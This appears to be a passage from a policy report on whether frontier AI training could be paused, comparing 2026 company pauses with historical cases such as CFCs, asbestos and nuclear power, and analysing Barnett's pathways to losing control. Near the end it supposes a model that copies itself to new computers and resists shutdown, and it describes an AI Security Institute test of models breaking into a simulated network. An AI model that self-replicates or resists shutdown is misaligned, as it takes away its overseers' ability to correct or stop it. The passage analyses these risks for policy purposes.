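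Others doubted that the delay was real. When StanislavKrym posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already been planning to use its computing power for the later stages of their training. Another commenter thought that an insider would expose such a trick. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) gives the suspicion some support, pointing out that the delay does not apply to the rest of the company's research. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic let them publish the date on which it had originally planned to begin the next pretraining run.

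Some people also suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead. A limit on everybody would make it harder for Meta or SpaceXAI to catch up. In September, Amodei even presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing their commercial advantage. This is a good reason for outsiders to help write any such rules. But protecting a lead does not explain why Anthropic would delay its own model, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

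Another objection is that slowing down helps China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which makes six weeks a substantial delay. If every American company took the same six weeks and Chinese developers kept going, the United States would give up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. It could do this once or twice and keep more than half its lead. Four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead, so the objection is much stronger against repeated delays that China doesn't join. Better protection against theft would help preserve the lead, because a rival that steals a model doesn't have to spend months catching up.

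### The models released in the same months

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Mistral, a French company, published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance jobs, at least as well as a human professional. The best AI agent had scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the test a year earlier. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay.

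In June the government thought GPT-5.6 needed a restricted launch, and by December OpenAI was selling much more dangerous models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models some extra access.

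This does not prove that the pauses had no effect. A model released in November was probably in training well before then, and a run that Anthropic postpones until January would not have led to a product in 2026 anyway. Any slowdown from the delays should show up in releases during 2027. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about six weeks and Anthropic's delay is about as long, which is not a lot compared with a year in which AI improved this much.

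### The cryptography findings

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed.

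The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Under the request, a small team would do any further work and coordinate with the agency. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

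If the report is accurate, an American security agency asked developers to stop some of their research because of an ability AI had just demonstrated. No official had gone that far over GPT-5.6 or the Hugging Face attack. But this was only a request, and it covered only one subject. Complying would not have reduced the general ability that made the discovery possible, and the next model will presumably be better at mathematics whether or not anyone uses it to study codes.

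The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects foreign intelligence, and a secret weakness in other countries' codes would be very useful for that. A small team working with the agency might be there to contain the danger, exploit it, or both. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. The separate discoveries by two companies support her argument.

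### Which limits were binding

| Measure | Dates in 2026 | What it limited | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June | Release | Yes, by government order |
| Restricted launch of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Release | No, OpenAI agreed to a request |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks from late July | Some training of its newest models | No, the company's own decision |
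| OpenAI's second pause | Late September to 23 October | Training of its most advanced models | No, the company's own decision |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Neither, since it covers controls, audits and oversight | No |
| Anthropic's delay | November until at least January | Pretraining of its next model | No, the company's own decision |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | Use of new models to build better ones | No, the company's own decision |
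| Reported NSA request | Early December | Research on cryptography | No |

The only binding measure in the table lasted less than three weeks and did not restrict training. It also had the weakest evidence of danger behind it, if Anthropic's tests are right. The US government could act within days when it wanted to, but it imposed nothing comparable on OpenAI's training after the far more alarming Hugging Face attack.

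### How well each view predicted the year

The view that visible danger makes people want to stop held up best among the people who build AI. An attack that injured nobody and did little economic damage led OpenAI to pause and was one of Amodei's two stated reasons for wanting to slow down. More than a thousand employees signed a letter about it or something close to it. Someone who expected only a catastrophe to change minds would have predicted a weaker response. But the view is also meant to explain how governments come to impose a halt, and the attack did not have that effect on the American president.

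Trump behaved much more as the racing view would predict. He justified going ahead by citing America's lead over China. Even the export controls fit, since on paper they took the models away from foreigners and left Americans free to use them. But a government that cared only about racing would not have held back GPT-5.6 while competitors were catching up, or set up a channel to tell China about American accidents. The leading companies fit the view worst, because they knew they were in a close race and still asked for limits that would apply to themselves. They kept releasing models while asking for those limits, though, so the race affected what they did more than what they said.

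The view that dependence prevents a halt is harder to assess, because nobody in power tried to impose one. Technology leaders seem to have helped weaken the executive order in May, and the government quickly let customers use Fable again. But two companies with enormous computing bills delayed training that they were counting on for future income, one of them just after selling shares to the public. A few weeks' delay costs far less than a halt, however, and investors could expect both companies to resume. Trump also refused to slow down long before the cost of doing so became the main obstacle, so the year's events provide little evidence about whether governments could withstand the losses from a real halt.

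## Which force prevailed with earlier technologies

Earlier technologies offer better evidence than the events of 2026 about whether governments can bear the losses from a halt. Governments have made people give up some products that millions used every day, and have left others on sale for decades after learning that those products killed people.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of such cases, published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked, for each case, when the first credible scientific warning came, and when and how regulators and others acted on it. The table puts similar questions to nine civilian cases. The gap is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding limit, however weak.

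| Case | First credible warning | Widespread use | First binding limit | Gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1980s | 1976, rules for US government-funded research | 3 years | Officials relaxed the rules within a few years |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1971 | Never | 1990, German ban | 19 years | Many other countries banned it |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1960s | 1978, US ban on most uses in spray cans | 4 years | A treaty in 1987; rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 |
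| Nuclear power in Italy | 1957 | Never above about 5% of electricity | 1987, referendum | 30 years | The last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 1957 | 1980s | 2002, phase-out law | 45 years | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | After the First World War | 1931, dust rules for factories | 33 years | A full ban in 1999 |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1922 | 1930s | 1973, limits on lead content | 51 years | The phase-out ended in 1995 |
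| Fossil fuels | 1897 | 19th century | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 100 years | They still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| Large banks | 2005 | Long before | 2010, new capital rules | 5 years | The biggest banks grew |

Some of the dates are debatable. The nuclear date is that of an American government study of the worst accident a reactor might have. *Climate change*, by Grassl and Metz, dates the first credible warning about fossil fuels to 1897. But Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish scientist who linked coal to warming at about that time, was not alarmed by it and worried more about Scandinavia getting colder. Counting from 1965, when scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide, the gap is 32 years instead of 100.

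### Limits that came before wide use

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. One such experiment was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions, which the US government turned into rules for the research it funded. The government loosened those rules as the experiments went on without causing harm, and by 1982 human insulin made by bacteria was on sale.

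Alarm therefore prevailed for about seven months. It was enough to stop the research while nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and researchers gave up very little by waiting.

Limits on reproductive cloning have lasted much longer. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned in 1971 that somebody might soon clone a human. Germany banned human cloning in 1990, six years before the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell. Hardly anyone has wanted to clone a person since, so governments have rarely had to enforce the limits. The United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning.

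These are the only cases in the table in which people limited research itself, as a halt to frontier training would. Stopping a technology before people rely on it is not always as easy as these cases make it look. Scientists also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol before either was in wide use, and governments did almost nothing to keep them from spreading.

### CFCs: thirteen years from warning to treaty

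Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Reported output of CFC-11, one of the two most common kinds, rose from about 9,000 tonnes in 1950 to 370,000 tonnes in 1974, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. They said losing a tenth of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. The CFC industry fought back hard. One trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

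DuPont had more than half of American capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in their other uses. Spray cans accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers had cheaper alternatives for most of them. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would switch, and others followed. Nearly every American company had already stopped by the time the US government banned non-essential uses in 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe kept using CFC sprays.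 World output of CFC-11 fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 1979.

Alarm about ozone loss then faded. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future loss to between 2% and 4%, from well over 10% a few years earlier. Journalists lost interest, and the Reagan administration did not want more regulation. CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam grew until they more than made up for the lost spray-can sales.

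DuPont stopped paying for research into CFC substitutes. According to DuPont (1986), its research, published in 1980, had already identified several environmentally acceptable compounds suited to some existing uses. But these cost more than CFCs, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs were legal. Anyone writing in 1984 would probably have concluded that dependence had prevailed.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. American satellites had missed the change because their computers threw out such low readings as errors. Formal treaty talks began in December 1986, and in September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production and then required cuts that would halve consumption by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

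In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty was a preventive measure against a danger nobody had yet proved, whereas the European Environment Agency (2003) describes the ozone hole as the trigger. During the talks, most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes, and thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. Proof that CFCs were responsible came only in March 1988. In March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the hole, governments had already agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer.

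Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone hole was a political trigger, though not a scientific one, which seems right. The 1985 cooperation agreement set no limits, and people who had ignored a gradual decline in ozone could easily picture a hole. The largest producer's earlier switch to supporting limits also contributed.

DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986. Its scientists had concluded that rising production would cause significant ozone loss. The company also had commercial reasons. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left it with too many factories and thin profits, while European producers could still sell to spray-can makers. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, fewer companies could make them, and buyers of refrigerators would barely notice the difference. But the market for substitutes would exist only if governments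 restricted CFCs.

DuPont badly weakened the argument that CFCs were indispensable when it turned against them. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, officials who wanted a phase-out had a much better case. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) adds that the president's economic advisers helped win over a divided cabinet. European governments resisted longer. Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

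After the proof arrived in 1988, DuPont called for a complete phase-out of CFCs, though its officials still thought alternatives for the most important uses were at least five years away, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Governments therefore committed before the substitutes were ready, but only after the companies that would have to invent them said they could be developed. By 2017, countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls.

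The early American ban on CFC spray cans restricted American companies but not their foreign rivals, which unintentionally gave DuPont a reason to want rules for everyone. A domestic limit on frontier AI could similarly give American developers a reason to want a worldwide limit, if they expected to lose less from it than from a national one.

Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated that if governments had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with technology that already existed, the ozone hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner. They do not call the delay unreasonable, because scientists in the 1970s expected noticeable ozone losses only in the middle of the 21st century. They also write that few consumers noticed the eventual change, which makes DuPont's early warnings about jobs look very exaggerated.

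### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Large-scale mining of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the warnings to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who wrote in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor named Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked whether the others had died. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

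At that point the country hardly depended on asbestos. Controlling the dust or using something else would have been fairly easy, so dependence poorly explains why officials did so little. The harm fell on a small number of factory workers, and the officials who read about it did not follow it up. American and Canadian insurers acted sooner, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

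In 1930 a government study of 363 British workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. This evidence was hard to dismiss, and the government introduced dust regulations in 1931. The regulations applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years. They did not cover builders and insulation workers, who often breathed in more dust than factory workers.

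Asbestos use then grew enormously. According to OSHwiki, a website on workplace safety, shipbuilding in the two world wars increased demand, and use peaked in western Europe and North America in the 1970s. By then the evidence of harm was overwhelming. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his study. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year and can result from only a few months of exposure.

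People now said they could not do without asbestos. The medical journal The Lancet argued in 1967 that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw such a valuable and often irreplaceable material. Gee and Greenberg find little evidence that it was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses. These spread slowly because asbestos companies formed cartels to obstruct them, and because asbestos sold at a low price that did not include the cost of the deaths it caused.

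The long delay between exposure and illness also helped the industry. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40, so the people dying had worked in the dustier factories of the past. Companies could say that conditions had improved since then, and nobody could prove them wrong for decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

Change finally came partly because the public could see the victims. In 1982 British television showed a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. Doll criticised it as unscientific and emotional, but the government quickly tightened the rules. In the same year lawsuits drove Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, into bankruptcy while it was still profitable.

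Annual asbestos imports into what is now the European Union fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. Britain and the EU did not ban asbestos completely until 1999, when most of the dependence had gone. Some countries banned it sooner, including the Netherlands in 1993. A Dutch study cited by Gee and Greenberg estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected there by 2030. In the United States, a court threw out most of a 1989 ban, and the EPA did not issue another until 2024. Mines elsewhere still produce more than a million tonnes a year.

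Governments acted faster on CFCs than on asbestos, although the evidence against asbestos was stronger. They agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had proved that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, but left asbestos on sale for 35 years after experts agreed that it caused a deadly cancer. One reason is that ozone loss threatened everybody, including the people negotiating the treaty, while asbestos mostly killed manual workers. Another is that DuPont could make substitutes for its CFCs, while asbestos mining companies mostly stood to lose business to other firms.

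A danger from superintelligence is more like ozone loss, since it would threaten politicians and executives too, while job losses from AI are more like asbestos because they harm particular workers.

On the second, AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if they have to stop building stronger models. A conditional pause might be different. If developers could resume only after meeting a demanding safety standard, the company that expected to meet it first would have a reason like DuPont's to support the rule. That could help the rule pass, but the company would also have an interest in making the standard easy for it to meet.

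### Leaded petrol and fossil fuels

Sales of leaded petrol also stopped early on, but the halt didn't last. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", or burning fuel too early. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about the compound in 1922. Within two years about a dozen workers making it had died, and many others were hallucinating. New York State banned sales, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended them nationwide while a committee of scientists investigated.

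The committee had seven months and studied 252 people. It found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it warned that longer exposure might cause harm it could not yet detect, and it asked for the research to continue. The government never funded any further research, and for about forty years the industry paid for all of it. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, although blends with alcohol worked about as well.

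Leaded petrol disappeared mainly because of another technology, the catalytic converter. American carmakers needed converters to meet the air-pollution limits in a 1970 law, and lead ruins them. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, announced that it would phase out the fuel. In the 1980s the German government wanted converters because car exhaust was damaging the country's forests, and it helped Britain get lead-free petrol adopted across Europe.

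Alarm about children's health did help bring about the move to lead-free petrol in Britain. The government refused to require lead-free petrol in 1981. Two years later, after a well-funded public campaign and with an election approaching, an official recommendation to require it was published, and the government accepted it within half an hour.

The transition cost less than people had feared. Needleman and Gee include work by German researchers who found that it had an insignificant effect on the national economy. The researchers blame the earlier, much higher estimates on the vested interests that had supported those estimates.

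Industry does not always exaggerate, however. CFCs and the lead in petrol were small parts of the products that contained them. Fossil fuels, by contrast, heat homes, move goods and generate electricity, and for most of the twentieth century nothing could replace them at a similar price. Several countries also depend on the income from selling them. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only in rich countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

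Even dependence on coal has weakened where substitutes have become cheap. Britain, the first country to industrialise with coal, closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. Gas, wind and other sources had been replacing coal for decades. But people worldwide burned more coal that year than when the Kyoto Protocol was signed.

### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

Nuclear power in Italy is the clearest case of an accident ending a country's use of an established technology. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. Italy had relied little on its reactors, which supplied less than 5% of its electricity.

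Germany gave up more, since its reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010. That year, Angela Merkel's government extended their operating lives. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest ones to close for three months. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

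Fukushima would probably not have had this effect without the decades of campaigning before it. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had grown partly out of it. It also had a 2002 phase-out law that Merkel had only recently weakened, and restoring that policy was much easier than creating a new one would have been.

Unlike Italy, France kept nuclear power after Chernobyl. Reactors supplied about 70% of its electricity, and it had no quick way to replace them. Japan, which had got almost 30% of its electricity from reactors, shut them all within about two years of the 2011 Fukushima accident, then began restarting some in 2015 because imported fuel was expensive. These countries differed in many other ways, but the same alarm seems to have less effect where dependence is greater.

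Germany could also close its reactors alone, because they gave it no military advantage and no neighbour could dominate it by keeping theirs. A government considering a halt to frontier AI would not have that assurance unless its rivals stopped too.

### Banks after 2008

In August 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned a meeting of central bankers that modern finance encouraged people to take hidden risks. Several attendees dismissed the warning. Three years later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, lending fell sharply around the world, and millions of people lost their jobs.

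The 2008 financial crisis caused great alarm, and governments responded. In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators from the major economies agreed to make banks fund themselves with much more shareholders' money. The minimum rose from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new safety buffer.

But nobody could close the banks, because people needed them to get paid and firms needed them to borrow. Governments rescued most of the large ones, often by merging weak banks into stronger ones. JPMorgan Chase, the biggest American bank, grew from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024. Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. When one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, the government guaranteed all its deposits, even those above the insured limit.

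This may be the best guide to what would follow a serious AI accident once the world relied on AI services. Governments would probably impose tests, audits and security rules, and keep the services running. A government that rescued a failing AI company would also have a financial stake in the company's success.

### Why some pauses end quickly and others never do

A 2023 post, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides past moratoria on technologies into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Its examples of the first kind are the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the 2014 pause in funding for gain-of-function research and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. Its examples of the second are the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit.

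The post uses these examples to argue that a "temporary" pause on AI could easily become permanent. It estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal limits, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might do this openly or keep extending a short pause, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear closure. They might also write rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building reactors is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990, which the post attributes partly to such rules.

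The argument for extension by default is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced AI system is safe. If governments demanded proof before lifting a pause, they might wait decades.

The history is less consistent than this. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed before a treaty replaced it, and a second gain-of-function pause followed the first. People have also lifted pauses without proof of safety. The committee on leaded petrol let sales resume while admitting that the fuel might turn out to be harmful, and the Asilomar scientists went back to work with precautions that did not guarantee safety.

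Demand seems to explain the difference better than proof does. Scientists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, and oil and car companies wanted leaded petrol. Very few people wanted to clone a human being, which fits Anders Sandberg's remark about what is easy to ban. Many people and companies want better AI, so a pause would be more likely to end early than to become permanent. An AI accident as frightening as Fukushima could change that if enough of the public had already turned against AI.

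### How often alarm prevailed

These cases are not a random sample. The European Environment Agency chose the hazards in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) to examine whether people could have acted soon enough to prevent harm, so the collection contains many failures. Technologies that people stopped early leave few victims and are easy to forget. For example, the United States abandoned plans for a fleet of supersonic airliners in 1971. Andersen and colleagues partly credit warnings about the ozone layer, though cost and noise also mattered a great deal. Warnings that proved false are also missing from these cases.

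Most of these limits also removed a product people were using, which takes time. Rich countries took about nine years after the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production, and Germany took twelve to close its reactors after Fukushima. A halt to frontier training would not require replacing anything in people's homes, so it could take effect much faster.

On the other hand, none of these technologies could improve itself. A kilogram of CFCs was no more dangerous in 1987 than in 1974, so the world could take thirteen years to decide what to do about them. It might have less than three years to decide about AI once AI systems are doing most of the research on their successors.

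With those reservations, alarm ended or prevented use in four of the nine cases: cloning, CFCs, and nuclear power in Italy and Germany. Dependence has clearly prevailed so far with fossil fuels and banks. It also helped to keep asbestos and leaded petrol in use for decades, although weak alarm was a bigger reason for the early neglect in both cases. Neither force prevailed with recombinant DNA, because the alarm faded before anyone depended on it.

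The proportion of cases in which alarm prevailed means little, but the conditions are fairly consistent. In every such case, people either had not started to rely on the technology or could expect to replace what it did. Where substitutes existed, a shocking event could end the technology's use many years sooner, especially if campaigners had prepared for such an event or an important producer stood to gain.

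This suggests that halting AI training would be easier than shutting down AI services, because for most users today's models are a fairly good substitute for models that don't exist yet. If a halt came late and also switched off models that hospitals, banks and software companies were using, it would be much more like giving up fossil fuels.

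## Whether evidence of danger arrives before or after lock-in

Governments banned asbestos and CFCs long after the first warnings, but they could still enforce the bans. Mines and chemical plants are hard to hide, and inspectors could close them one at a time. A halt to frontier AI, by contrast, might become unenforceable, even if governments had convincing evidence of danger, public support and the will to act.

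Lock-in can therefore be political or technical. It is political when a halt has become too damaging for any government to choose, mostly because of the dependence described earlier. It is technical when governments could choose a halt but not enforce it, because too many people could train or run dangerous models without inspectors finding out.

Evidence of danger that arrives after political lock-in may still bring about a halt, because frightened voters may accept losses that they refused a month before, as Germans did after Fukushima. It probably comes too late after technical lock-in, when thousands of people have downloaded a model and no one can retrieve it, however alarmed the public becomes.

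### Fifteen ways to lose control

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its 2025 draft agreement, so the list is mostly about what would make that agreement unworkable.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
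|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help |
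| Political feasibility | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical changes such as a war | |

Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The five pathways with the worst rating, almost impossible to reverse, are all technical. States that refuse inspections today might accept them later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their nuclear weapons despite deep mistrust, but nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a better algorithm.

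These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and MIRI wants a halt soon, which gives Barnett a reason to stress how quickly the opportunity is disappearing. But that would be a reason to exaggerate every pathway, so it doesn't explain why the technical ones are rated worse. The order seems right, and growing dependence may be the most visible obstacle to a late halt but not the most permanent.

Better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power, because the limit works only while dangerous training needs a lot of it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 high-end chips without monitoring. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 of these chips today, and the length of the training run stayed the same, 16 would be enough after about eight years at the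 slowest of these rates and about two years at the fastest.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would see plenty of signs that their limits were becoming too loose if progress were steady, but they might see hardly any if it jumped.

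Chips are easier to control. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But the number of chips outside those data centres is growing, partly through smuggling, and a hidden stock is dangerous if it is big enough for one large training run, however small its share of the total. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. Talk of a future halt could therefore make it harder to enforce.

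### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Eight of the other pathways could lead directly to what Barnett calls a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could itself cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build a model that could, or could be modified to do either.

Until such a model exists, enforcing a halt only requires controlling training, which takes tens of thousands of chips. Once it exists, enforcement also requires controlling who uses the model, which may run on just a few chips.

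Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because a government could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone. Training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, so a copy would fit on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof records of the training would not prove deletion, because somebody with access to the hardware might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as its power use, and the developer would find this easier than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

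This makes it hard even for honest governments to go back. Each might keep a copy in case the other has kept one, although both would prefer that neither did.

Releasing the weights publicly would be worse, because governments would have to find every small cluster that could run them. If the model could also copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown, only desperate options would remain. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be sure to work.

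How much damage a single hidden copy could do depends on what the model can do. If it can guide somebody through making a biological weapon, one copy may be enough. If it is dangerous because it can do AI research, one copy running on a few chips does the work of a small team at most. To match a large company, a secret project would need many copies and a lot of computing power for experiments, and inspectors would be more likely to find a project of that size. Technical lock-in would therefore probably be gradual for AI research but could be sudden for weapons.

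Technical lock-in could also make political lock-in worse. If existing services used dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor how everyone uses those models. If nobody trusted the monitoring, governments might have to disconnect the chips from power and let foreign inspectors verify it. Hospitals and software companies would then lose the models they use now.

### The argument against waiting

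Under the heading "Why not wait and pause later?" in the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set cautious limits rather than risk passing the danger point. They also argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, for the reasons above, and that waiting allows chips to spread. They thought governments probably had no large secret AI facilities in 2025, but might build some once they recognised what superintelligence would mean for their power.

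Barnett finds no clear "points of no return", so governments may learn where a threshold was only after crossing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could build a dangerous successor with little human help. Nor does anyone know before training a model what it will be able to do.

Collingridge assumed that people would eventually learn of a technology's harms and regret that they could no longer easily prevent them. Barnett worries that people may not even know they have lost the ability to prevent the harms. A government could wrongly believe for years that it still had the option of a halt.

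This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support any particular deadline. If nobody can locate the point of no return, nobody can show that it is close. A campaigner could have made the same argument in 2020. Whether to act on it now depends on other evidence about how fast AI is improving.

### How a pause runs down

Even a pause that begins in time may become harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind, to find out how long each side would have to react if the other cheated.

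If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower takes 12 months to close its 6-month lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research.

Suppose that both countries keep the agreement for a while. Neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep buying chips to serve customers and do safety research, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to use. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started after one year of the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two. The leader looks just as far ahead as before, but it has less than half as long to discover the secret project and restart its own.

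Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. When $D$ is the chance of discovery in time, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,(1-D) + 1 \times D$$

so $D$ must be at least 32%. To reach 32% within a shorter time, inspectors have to work harder each month, which costs more. Keeping the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

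| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough inspection | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

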